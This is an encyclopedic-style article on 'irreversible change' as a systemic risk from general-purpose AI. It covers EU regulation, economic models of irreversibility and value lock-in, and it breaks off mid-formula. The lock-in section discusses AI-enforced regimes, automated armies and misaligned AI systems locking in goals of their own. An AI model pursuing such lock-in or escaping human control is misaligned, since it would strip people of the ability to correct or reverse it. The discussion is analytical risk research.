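# Irreversible change as a systemic risk from general-purpose AI

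## The category and the taxonomy it belongs to

"Irreversible change" is a category of risk from artificial intelligence that covers lasting harm to social structures, cultural norms and human relationships that may be hard or impossible to undo. It comes from *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, November 2024), which sorts the academic literature on large-scale AI risks into 13 groups and defines this one in a single sentence. Most of what the category might mean in practice has to come from other scholars, who have written at length about whether AI could keep values or institutions fixed for a very long time, or slowly take influence away from people.

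General-purpose AI means AI models that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A hiring tool, a search engine and a tutoring app may all run on the same model, so one flaw or side effect can reach much of a society at once. European lawmakers wrote extra duties for the most advanced of these models and borrowed the term "systemic risk" from finance for the harms those duties should prevent.

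### Systemic risk in finance and in EU law

Systemic risk has a fairly settled meaning in finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces the term through the bank runs of the 1930s and the crisis of 2008. A much-cited definition by George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott describes it in terms of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns of its parts. Steven Schwarcz later added that one event sets off a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets. If a bank fails and its creditors then cannot pay their own creditors, for example, losses spread through the connections between them.

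The EU AI Act uses a different test for systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

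Under the Act's test, a harm can be systemic even if every institution it touches survives. This matters for irreversible change because a society whose norms have shifted for the worse may still run smoothly, and a bank supervisor would see no systemic risk in it.

Uuk and colleagues adopt the Act's definition and acknowledge that it differs from the financial one. They expect the Act, as the first comprehensive AI law, to set a precedent for others. But they read the definition loosely, as "large-scale societal risks", and don't apply its condition about advanced capabilities. They searched for literature on AI in general, and one of the papers they included is about low-level, narrow AI. So a category's inclusion in the taxonomy is not evidence that it would meet the legal definition. Hacker and colleagues think the law is wrong to require advanced capabilities, since older and smaller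 models can also do large-scale damage.

### How Uuk and colleagues built the taxonomy

In May 2024 the team tested two search strategies on Web of Science, Scopus and the legal database MyHein. The strategy they kept combined terms for AI with fixed phrases such as "existential risk", "structural harm" and "societal impact". About 25% of its test results were relevant, against 13% for the looser search. None of the phrases refers to permanence, lock-in or reversibility, so the search found documents about irreversible change only if they also used the vocabulary of catastrophe or societal harm.

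The full search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers independently screened all the titles and abstracts. They checked 112 documents in full and kept 86. In what they call a "rapid review", they noted which risks and causes the documents discussed, and grouped the results into 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk, where a source is anything that causes or contributes to a harm. They left a more thorough coding of the texts for a later version.

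The other twelve categories, in alphabetical order, are control (AI acting against human interests), democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance (failures of regulation and oversight), harms to non-humans, information, power (its concentration among those who control AI), security, and warfare.

Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 86 documents had not been peer reviewed, that the keywords came from a brief and unstructured reading, and that they take no position on whether any of the risks is plausible. They also give no count of documents per category, so a reader cannot tell how many the irreversible change category draws on. Its inclusion in the taxonomy therefore shows little more than that the concern exists in the literature.

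The later version does not seem to have appeared. An undated notice for a talk by Uuk, *Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, describes the taxonomy as "early findings" and gives the same counts. Atoosa Kasirzadeh co-wrote both the taxonomy and the paper with Hacker and Edwards, and the June 2026 conference version of that paper still cites the 2024 preprint.

### The definition, part by part

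The definition covers "profound negative long-term changes" in three things: a society's structures, its cultural norms and the relationships between people. It adds that undoing these changes "may be difficult or impossible".

Uuk and colleagues set no threshold for "profound". The word "negative" excludes lasting changes that people have reason to welcome, such as the end of a cruel custom, but they offer no standard for distinguishing these from negative changes. That is awkward in a category about norms, because a change in norms can also change what people count as harm.

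The "long-term" condition is similar to the condition about reversal, but not identical. A change can last a century because nobody tries to undo it, and another can be undone after five years of failed attempts. Presumably a change must be both long-lasting and hard to reverse to qualify.

The three objects have no definitions either. In ordinary usage, social structures are the stable arrangements of a society, such as its institutions, classes and division of work. Cultural norms are shared expectations about how to behave, and human relationships are the ties between particular people. The list leaves out the buildup of carbon in the atmosphere, the extinction of species and human deaths, which are about as irreversible as any change can be.

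The loosest words in the definition are at its end. They cover changes ranging from the "difficult", which could include one that a determined government might undo in ten years at great expense, to the "impossible", which nobody can ever undo. "May" loosens the definition further, because a change can qualify if it is only suspected of being hard to reverse. Elsewhere Uuk and colleagues place irreversible changes to human society among "existential considerations", which suggests that they had the severe cases in mind, but the definition also admits milder ones.

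Uuk and colleagues do not name the documents on which the category is based. Their appendix includes sample quotations about types of risk, but all of these appear to illustrate either control or democracy. The closest to irreversibility comes from a 2016 article on regulating AI by M. U. Scherer, who warns that control over a system that learns "may be difficult to regain". Losing control of a machine is quite different from a change in how people live together.

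The list of included documents has three better candidates, though the match is an inference from their titles and subjects. *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) defines transformative AI partly by practically irreversible change. A 2022 survey by Clarke and Whittlestone covers AI's possible long-term effects on science, cooperation, power, epistemics and values. *The blended future of automation and AI* (Khogali and Mekid, 2023) covers long-term societal and ethical effects of automation, and its subtitle is perhaps the closest of the three to the category's wording. Only the Clarke and Whittlestone survey appears in the sample quotations about risks, and the quoted passage is about democracy.

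The 50 sources of risk do not clarify the category either, because Uuk and colleagues do not link them to particular categories. Some seem to fit irreversible change, such as the progressive replacement of human roles by AI or the use of AI surveillance to keep totalitarian regimes in place.

### A kind of risk or a property of risks

Most of the other categories name either what is harmed (democracy, the economy, the environment) or what causes the harm (AI outside human control, concentrated power, weapons). Irreversible change also names what is harmed, but it adds how long the harm lasts and how hard it is to undo. Harms in any of the other twelve categories could also be lasting and hard to undo. If a government used AI surveillance to end free elections for good, the case would belong under democracy, under irreversible change because elections are part of a social structure, and probably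 under power as well. Uuk and colleagues give no rule for choosing a category when a case fits more than one.

Overlap between categories is a minor flaw on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses three categories, misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks from widespread deployment, and explicitly says they are not mutually exclusive. But overlap makes risks harder to count or compare. A ministry that divided its budget among the 13 categories would either pay for the election case twice or leave it to whichever office noticed it first.

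The EU's Code of Practice takes the opposite approach. The Code, prepared by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for AI companies to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk in English. Appendix 1.2.2 lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" as one of six "contributing characteristics" of systemic risks, along with others such as speed and a tendency to cascade. A risk has this characteristic if it creates "persistent changes that require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", or changes that are permanent. Irreversible change is not among the four specified risks that companies signing the Code must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

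A lasting change in norms or relationships could still enter a company's assessment indirectly. The company must list possible risks from five broad types, one of which is risks to society as a whole. It then analyses the nature of each risk, including its reversibility, and decides which ones are systemic. The drafters' examples for the five types include democratic processes, public mental health and concentration of power, but nothing on norms or relationships. Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies will use this process for discrimination or environmental harm, which are both among the examples. Companies are presumably even less likely to use it for a risk that the examples omit.

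The Code mentions irreversibility again in its reporting rules. If a company's model contributes to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, the company has two days from learning of the model's involvement to send a first report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. This is the shortest deadline in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Death is irreversible too, so irreversibility alone cannot determine the deadline. The rule also assumes that an incident has a date. Uuk and colleagues observe that systemic risks are usually cumulative, closer to climate change than to a sudden event. If people's trust in one another declined slowly, nobody could say when the two-day period should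 start.

The Code appears to be unchanged since publication. In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still gave July 2025 as the publication date and mentioned no revision. A 2026 study by the Commission's digital department (DG CNECT), *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, interprets one of the chapter's commitments with the same measures as before. The chapter's chairs had asked for regular reviews, for instance every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. The wording now has more force. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's general-purpose duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests to companies three weeks later.

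There is a strong case for treating irreversibility as a property of risks rather than a separate category, and Kasirzadeh has since helped to make it. Hacker and colleagues count potential irreversibility as one of four dimensions of systemic risk, together with scale, collective harm and complexity, and they apply it to different problems. Apologies and model updates cannot undo the effects of systematic exclusion in large-scale discrimination. People may correct individual hallucinations (false statements that AI models produce), but the cumulative damage to trust in information is hard to repair. Carbon stays in the air for centuries. A separate category fits the climate case worst, because climate harm is the most permanent of these harms but lies outside all three of the category's objects.

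The Code's requirements also give a practical reason. For each specified risk, a company must define measurable tiers based on what its model can do. Testers can check whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but it is hard to imagine a test for whether a model will permanently change how people make friends. A company asked for such a test would probably submit something meaningless.

Treating irreversible change as its own category draws attention to risks that might otherwise be missed. If irreversibility is only a property of other risks, nobody asks about it when a risk isn't on the list. For example, over a generation people might turn to AI companions for advice and comfort and lose the habit of relying on one another, while elections go on, the economy grows, and no court finds that anyone's rights have been violated. Of the 13 categories, irreversible change is the only one that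 obviously covers this. It is also easily left out. In December 2024, a month after the taxonomy, Uuk's expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) used four categories taken from the Act: critical sectors, democratic processes, weapons and public health, and bias. The experts had no category in which to consider lasting changes to norms or relationships as such.

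On balance, the property view seems right about permanence, but the category is still useful because it covers norms and relationships, which the other twelve mostly leave out. A taxonomy can classify permanence separately from subject. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database that classifies each risk once by its cause and once by its domain. Uuk co-wrote the database's publication, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). Neither the cause nor the domain classification covers reversibility, but a third classification could. The category would then become something like "social and cultural change", and researchers would score all 13 categories for how hard the harm is to undo. They would need to know how much effort counts as "extraordinary", or how hard "difficult" is, and neither the taxonomy nor the Code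 contains a threshold.

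## What makes a social change irreversible

Ecological economists needed a definition of irreversibility before AI researchers did, because they had to specify what a country loses when it clears a forest. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defined reversibility as the ability to maintain or restore a system's function. He judged it by three variables: how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the change, and whether anything can substitute for what is lost. He treated reversibility as a matter of degree, ranging from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility at the far end.

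In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone turned these variables into three conditions for irreversible change. The effects of the change last a long time, undoing it is impossible or extremely expensive, and it creates, destroys or damages something without a functional equivalent (nothing else can do the same job).

Whether a loss counts as irreversible depends heavily on the condition about functional equivalents. If a flood destroys a bridge and the town builds another, the loss was reversible in this sense because people can cross the river again, even though the old bridge is gone. But Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, point out that a community may value a sacred grove or a burial site for itself, and then a new grove does not make up for the old one. Verbruggen allows for this by letting substitutability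 depend on how much weight people give to strict identity and how much to function. Few people think a friend can be replaced by anyone who gives equally good advice, so in a category about norms and relationships, that weighting will often determine whether a change counts as irreversible.

### Practically irreversible change

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone doubt that anyone can be sure a change is irreversible in theory, so they use the weaker notion of practical irreversibility, which means that no motivated group could reverse the change with the will, knowledge and resources available by the time it has occurred. They describe two ways technology can cause such a change. People may come to depend on a technology too heavily to give it up, or the technology may alter incentives and behaviour in ways that are extremely hard to reverse.

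Practical irreversibility is the core of their definition of "transformative" AI, which has three levels:

- Narrowly transformative AI could cause practically irreversible change in one domain, such as warfare or education. Their historical analogue is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
- Transformative AI could cause such change across most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
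- Radically transformative AI could also radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends that people had thought practically irreversible. The analogues are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

The levels rank changes by how broad and extreme they are, not by how hard they are to undo, so a change at the lowest level could be as permanent as one at the highest.

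Whether a change is practically irreversible depends on the technology available, so that judgment can become outdated. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that very advanced AI might undo inequalities left by colonialism, which many people have regarded as more or less fixed, though they add that it could also entrench them. Calling a change permanent therefore involves predicting what later technology will be able to do.

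### Restoring what, for whom, by when and at what cost

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because time runs in one direction. A couple who spent July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. So a claim of irreversibility has to describe the state to restore in terms general enough that someone could conceivably restore it. "Teenagers mostly ask each other for advice" is general enough, unlike "life as it was in 2015".

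Whether a change is reversible also depends on who is expected to reverse it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count a change as reversible if any group anywhere is able to reverse it. Pols and Romijn, who studied how biofuel companies acquired land in Tanzania, define reversibility relative to the people affected. If a village's fertile soil erodes and the village cannot afford to restore it, the loss is irreversible for the village, even if a national government could pay for the repair. Their definition seems better for judging harm, because outsiders who could help often don't. It oddly implies that the same change can be reversible for a rich community and irreversible for a poor one. Pols and Romijn accept this, and add that one loss can make the next harder to reverse by leaving the community with less money.

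Norms are a problem for both versions. If a group of parents were determined to get AI tutors out of their children's school, the main obstacle would be the other parents. A norm changes back only when many people go along, so the "motivated group" would have to include a large part of the society.

Whether a change counts as irreversible depends on the timescale, since a loss that lasts two generations is permanent for most of the people who suffer it, even though it is brief in geological terms. Pols and Romijn use a human timescale. Sunstein argues that for most losses it is more useful to ask what reversal would cost, since even lost forests can often grow back at some expense. The reversal cost is the effort, money and time needed to restore the earlier state or something that serves the same function.

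Reversing a social change can be much harder than preventing it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people handing skills over to AI. In the model, a society that delegates for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to recover. Reserving one task in five for people, roughly one AI-free day in a working week, preserves 92% more capability than the baseline when AI is highly capable. Nobody has observed a society go through this, so the estimate of centuries is only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

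Irreversibility is distinct from persistence, severity and harm. A persistent norm can be reversed. Smoking in offices and restaurants was normal in many countries for much of the twentieth century, until laws and changing opinion ended it within about a generation. Losing a wisdom tooth, one of Sunstein's examples, is irreversible but trivial. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that even severe disruption of a civilisation does not establish permanent loss. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why realistic routes to restoration would stay closed. An irreversible change can also be good, and Pols and Romijn mention education as an example.

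### Six test cases

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count the adoption of electricity, which hardly anyone regrets, as practically irreversible because eliminating electricity now would disrupt healthcare and trade and very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. A government could switch off its grid, so their judgment rests entirely on the harm this would cause.

Whether the change brought by nuclear weapons can be reversed depends on the state to be restored. Countries can dismantle warheads, and South Africa dismantled all of its own, but no country can erase the world's knowledge of how to build them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone have this in mind when they write that nuclear weapons permanently altered how great powers think about war.

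They exclude racial and gender bias in AI models from their framework because humanity has made much progress on such issues in the past century, which they say makes them "reversible to some significant degree". This is their least convincing verdict. A century is longer than the lifetime of nearly everyone a biased model might harm. The argument is also hard to reconcile with their remark that colonial inequality may be locked in for many nations. It would be better to assess the model separately from its effects. A company can retrain or withdraw a biased hiring model fairly cheaply, but doing so does not give the people it rejected the careers they might have had.

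Publishing a model's weights can be irreversible without causing an irreversible social change. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, the company cannot recall every copy, so it cannot return to a situation in which outsiders lack the model. But publishing the weights does not in itself change social structures, norms or relationships. The effects could fade within a few years as people move to better models, or they could last if someone uses a copy to do permanent damage.

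Whether a dead language can be revived depends largely on records. If nobody wrote it down or recorded it, no amount of money will bring it back. If good records exist, a determined community may be able to teach it to children again. Hebrew became an everyday spoken language again after many centuries, although Jews had never stopped using it for prayer and writing. Many descendants of a dead language's speakers would find it absurd to judge the loss by function alone, though by that test it might not count, because they can say what they need to say in another language.

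The norm of confiding in AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner, is the closest of the six to the category's wording and the hardest to judge. The technology is too new for anyone to know whether its effects last. Nothing physically prevents people from confiding in their friends again, but they need friends who are still willing and able to listen. If the companions comfort people as well as friends did, nobody has lost anything on the functional test. Someone who disagrees must value human friendship for itself or name a function that the companions fail to serve. For now, the strongest defensible claim is that such a norm could become practically irreversible.

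### Why irreversibility matters to a decision

Irreversibility deserves attention even when the possible harm is no larger than a reversible one. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gave an economic reason for this, and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Sunstein retells Arrow and Fisher's example of a redwood forest that the authorities can preserve or open to logging. If they log it now and later learn it was worth more standing, they cannot act on what they have learned, whereas preserving it leaves them free to log it later. Keeping a choice open until more is known has a value of its own, called option value.

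A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose a country can adopt an AI technology now or wait for one period. Adopting now yields 10 at once. In the second period it yields another 20 with probability 0.6, or a loss of 30 with probability 0.4. If the country waits, it gains nothing in the first period, finds out which case holds, and adopts only in the good one. The expected values are:

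- adopting now, with free reversal in the bad case: 10 + (0.6 × 20) = 22
- adopting now, with no possibility of reversal: 10 + (0.6 × 20) − (0.4 × 30) = 10
- waiting: 0.6 × 20 = 12

Under a conventional cost-benefit test, irreversible adoption, worth 10, would pass because never adopting is worth 0, but waiting is better than both. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as how much more waiting is worth than the best immediate commitment. Here that difference is 2.

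In most real cases, a change can be reversed at some cost. If reversal costs c, adopting now is worth 22 − 0.4c, which exceeds the value of waiting, 12, only if c is below 25. If c is between 25 and 30, the country would still reverse the change in the bad case, because otherwise it would lose 30, but it would have done better to wait. So a high enough reversal cost can make waiting the better choice even when the change is reversible and would be worth reversing.

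This partly answers the question of how hard "difficult" is. The threshold of 25 is the early gain (10) divided by the probability of the bad case (0.4), so it rises with the early gain and falls as harm becomes more likely. No single figure for "extraordinary" effort, the term used in the EU's Code of Practice, could therefore suit every decision.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that waiting reveals the truth. If the country learns nothing by waiting, adopting in the second period has an expected value of zero (12 − 12), and so does waiting. Adopting now is then better even if reversal is impossible. The OECD chapter also says that delay has no such benefit if it cannot reduce ignorance. Waiting beats irreversible adoption only if it reveals the truth more than five times in six. A government that wants to delay a technology for this reason should be able to say what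 it expects to learn.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. The example counts the 10 that the country forgoes by waiting, but if delay causes further losses of more than 2, for example because patients die before a new treatment arrives, waiting is no longer the better choice. Sunstein makes this objection to precaution in general. Cutting the use of fossil fuels may mean relying more on nuclear power, which also has irreversible risks, and nobody can recover the money spent on reducing emissions. After weighing the irreversible losses on each side, he still thinks the likely losses from climate change justify the investment.

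Another problem is that the example measures everything in one unit. Sunstein distinguishes option value from a second meaning of irreversibility, the loss of something unique that people do not value on the same scale as money. He thinks option value fits climate change and uniqueness fits the extinction of a species. The loss of a language seems closer to the loss of a species. Sunstein notes that unique things are not infinitely valuable, but scoring a language's death as −30 would leave out much of what its speakers' descendants care about.

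### Two models of AI adoption

Economists who have applied this reasoning to AI reached different conclusions, mainly because they disagree about how a society learns that a technology is harmful.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. The paper's motivating example is a school system that cannot roll back ChatGPT even after it becomes clear that students are learning less. In the model, society learns about the risk as time passes, because each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely.

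In their model, a sector should switch to the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds μ × λ × η × L. μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. L is the long-run loss from being stuck, meaning the old technology's output plus the net damage from the new one. If η were zero, the product would be zero and every sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive, so the model's case for delay comes entirely from irreversibility.

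Acemoglu and Lensman consider a case with a 20% chance of disaster, an even chance that a sector cannot switch back to the old technology, and damages of one to five times the sector's output. The best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay gives up little when the long-run benefits are so large. This holds only where the damage exceeds the benefit. In sectors with small damages, faster growth speeds up adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about the results, and the inputs are guesses, so the direction of the effects is more informative than the number of years.

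Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, allows for irreversible harm but assumes that people learn about harm only by using the technology. The more widely they adopt it in the first of two periods, the more likely they are to notice a problem before the second. If adoption is reversible, this favours adopting quickly, even for a planner who expects the harm to outweigh the benefit, provided the planner is not too pessimistic. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should hold back somewhat, while a moderately pessimistic one may adopt a little to learn about the harm.

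Suppose the country in the invented example can limit adoption to part of its economy, with gains and losses in proportion. In the first row below, the chance of noticing the harm depends only on time. In the second, as in Gans's model, it equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

| How the country learns | Free reversal | No reversal |
|---|---|---|
| By waiting | Adopt everywhere now (worth 22) | Wait (worth 12) |
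| Only by adopting | Adopt everywhere now (worth 22) | Adopt in about 92% of the economy now (worth about 10.1) |

The way the country learns determines whether it should wait or adopt almost everywhere if adoption is impossible to reverse, but makes no difference here if the country can reverse it without loss.

Whether people can recognise a harm before a technology is widely adopted depends on the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, which seems plausible for cyberattacks. Gans replies, in effect, that laboratory tests find direct effects but miss those that appear when everybody adjusts. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once a whole population uses it. Changes in norms are clearly the kind of harm Gans describes, because a norm consists of what most people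 do and expect of one another. But his case for rapid adoption is strongest when people can undo its effects, and they may not be able to undo a change in norms.

A limited trial of an AI companion would probably reveal little about changes in norms, because a few thousand testers would still live among friends and relatives who expect to hear from them. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first choose between full release and a test on a limited number of users, and then use the results to approve the system or withdraw it. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real case of such a test. In its model, the chance of learning anything rises with the number of testers, up to a number at which the information is certain. That number may be a small group or the entire population,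 and for changes in norms it is probably close to the entire population. A trial that covered a whole town would be more informative, but it would have to run for years, and the town might not be able to go back afterwards.

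## Lock-in: how values and institutions could be kept from changing

A town that had lived with AI companions for years might find it hard to go back because its earlier choices would have made some later choices easier and others harder. Economists call this path dependence, and their standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY became the standard through early accidents. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the machines that most typists knew, so QWERTY survived even though, in David's view, August Dvorak's layout of the 1930s was faster. He cited US Navy experiments in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

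Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990. They found that the Navy's experiments were poorly controlled and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. They gave more weight to a 1956 government study, in which typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout gained no advantage over typists who got extra practice on QWERTY. If they are right, QWERTY survived because switching never offered much benefit. Their argument about keyboards seems stronger, though other cases of path dependence may still be harmful. It can be hard to tell from the outside whether people are trapped in a convention or have no good reason to leave it.

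AI can create path dependence. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists path dependence among the mechanisms that amplify AI's environmental harm as AI becomes entrenched in social and technical systems.

Lock-in is a condition in which something actively or structurally keeps a feature of society from changing for a very long time. When the feature is a particular set of moral or political values, it is usually called value lock-in. Lock-in is stronger than path dependence, which makes change harder, because it can stop even people who are willing to make the effort. The QWERTY keyboard is a mild case of path dependence even if Dvorak's layout is better, since anyone can switch a computer to Dvorak in a minute and nobody will stop them.

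### How lock-in relates to the category

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list value lock-in among AI's systemic risks, alongside mass unemployment and concentrated power. They describe it as irreversibly fixing today's values and so limiting moral progress. This category is close to irreversible change but not identical to it.

Lock-in holds a state in place, and that state may be good. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, finds lock-in a scary possibility by default but can imagine good versions, such as permanent protection of human rights. Irreversible change as a systemic risk covers only harmful changes, including some that need no lock-in. For example, an unrecorded language is lost when its last speaker dies, and the loss lasts without anyone acting to maintain it.

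Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) draw a similar line in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*. They study effects on the far future, which they take to begin perhaps 100 years after the decision to develop or deploy an AI technology. AI could make a global catastrophe or human extinction more or less likely. It could do the same for lock-in, for instance by helping a totalitarian regime survive for an extremely long time. It could also cause some other persistent change in how good the world is, such as the end of all disease. Their 100-year starting point would exclude some changes that the category includes, such as a loss that lasts two generations.

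### Storing values without loss

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever, but none managed it. Karnofsky lists the reasons: rulers die, one generation replaces another, governments cannot watch everything, natural events upset their plans, rivals can attack from outside, and many governments want to improve things. He thinks advanced technology could greatly weaken all of these sources of change, except possibly rivals.

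*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) develops the argument furthest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work. The paper argues that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for at least millions of years. To last that long, an institution must also be strong enough to defend itself against everyone else.

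The text of a constitution or scripture can survive unchanged for centuries, but its accepted meaning shifts as its readers change. AI could allow the interpreter to be preserved along with the text. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a regime could take a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

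A snapshot is a file, and computers can protect a file by keeping several copies and replacing any that differ from the majority. Suppose a regime keeps five copies, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption between one check and the next. This method fails only if at least three copies are corrupted between the same two checks, which happens about once in 100,000 checks. With eleven copies, the majority is corrupted about once in two billion checks. But extra copies don't protect against an attacker who alters all of them.

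The claim about storage concerns what is possible, and it is the safest part of the argument. One objection is that errors in the original specification would be preserved too. Nobody has ever written down everything a society values, and a regime that tried would surely leave things out. This is an excellent reason not to attempt lock-in, but it doesn't make lock-in less stable. It makes the result more likely to be harmful, and so to count as a systemic risk.

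### Pursuing values without drift

Stored values have no effect unless someone acts on them. Even dictators need supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can abandon them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a dictator with an automated army, police force and bureaucracy would no longer depend on human supporters. AI could also search surveillance data for dissenters.

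An institution made of AI systems might still break down from within. Its systems would have to keep learning in order to cope with new conditions, and what they learned might change their goals or set them against one another. Resetting them to the snapshot every year would stop the drift but also erase that year's learning. The regime could try to restore only the goals and keep the new knowledge, but its engineers would need to separate the two inside a model and to have given the model the right goals in the first place. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that there is no widely agreed solution to aligning and controlling advanced AI. The claim about drift is therefore also a claim about what is possible, and it depends on solving that problem. Failure to solve it would not necessarily prevent lock-in, because misaligned AI systems might lock in goals of their own.

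The people in charge may also change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues' claim covers a wide variety of values, presumably including a constitution with an amendment procedure, so a society could use the same technology to preserve its ability to revise its values.

Karnofsky replies that an open society keeps getting new chances to choose lock-in, and may never get out if it chooses it even for a few years. If the chance of choosing it were 1% per century, it would add up to about 63% over 100 centuries. This assumes the chance never falls, but a society that valued openness would try to reduce it. Karnofsky himself describes a possible future in which people deliberately protect diversity and even some randomness.

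Values can also stay fixed because nobody wants to revise them. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a religious believer who uses future neuroscience to make their own beliefs much harder to change, never undoes the change, and then shapes their children's beliefs in the same way. This would lock in values within a family or sect without any government involvement.

### Keeping rivals out

Competition between societies is the most serious objection to extreme lock-in. A government with total control at home can still lose a war, and it may have to change to keep up with its neighbours. Karnofsky offers three replies. Whoever first automates research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The major powers might divide up territory, including in space, and bind themselves not to attack. Space settlements might be much easier to defend than to attack.

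All three are guesses about technology that doesn't exist. The claim that a dominant institution could prevent disruption also depends on one becoming dominant first. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways a global government could form. One country or coalition could outgrow all the others combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger joint institutions. They don't estimate how likely either is.

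Lock-in might not require a dominant power. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how two countries could build a treaty into their automated armies so that neither army can break it. Such a treaty could stay in force even if both countries came to regret it. Clarke and Whittlestone count tools for making binding agreements, for example on nuclear disarmament, among AI's possible benefits, but whether an unbreakable treaty is useful depends on its terms.

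Continued rivalry could also fix the future in a way that nobody chose. Karnofsky considers a world in which constant military competition favours beings that are aggressive and do little except acquire resources. Leaders and borders might keep changing while the general way of life stayed the same.

Finnveden and colleagues make a good case that extreme lock-in would be feasible with AGI, but feasibility is weak evidence of likelihood. Karnofsky describes himself as "far from confident in the thinking here". A change can count as lock-in even if it lasts much less than a million years. If a regime lasted 80 years because its police never changed sides, most of the people who lived under it would never see it end. Such a regime would need loyal machines and good surveillance, but not perfect storage or control of the whole world. This modest version seems more plausible and deserves more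 attention than one lasting millions of years.

### Models that learn from people who learned from models

Beliefs can become fixed without anyone planning it. Companies train language models on what people write and prefer, people take ideas from the models, and companies then train new models on what those people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that this loop could entrench existing beliefs, including false ones. They define lock-in as a set of ideas becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle, and they set no minimum duration.

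In one mathematical model, N agents, one AI and N − 1 people, try to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each agent makes a new, imperfect measurement. The people tell the AI what they believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports back. The people don't account for their own earlier opinions being part of the AI's answer, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

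The group is certain to settle on a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

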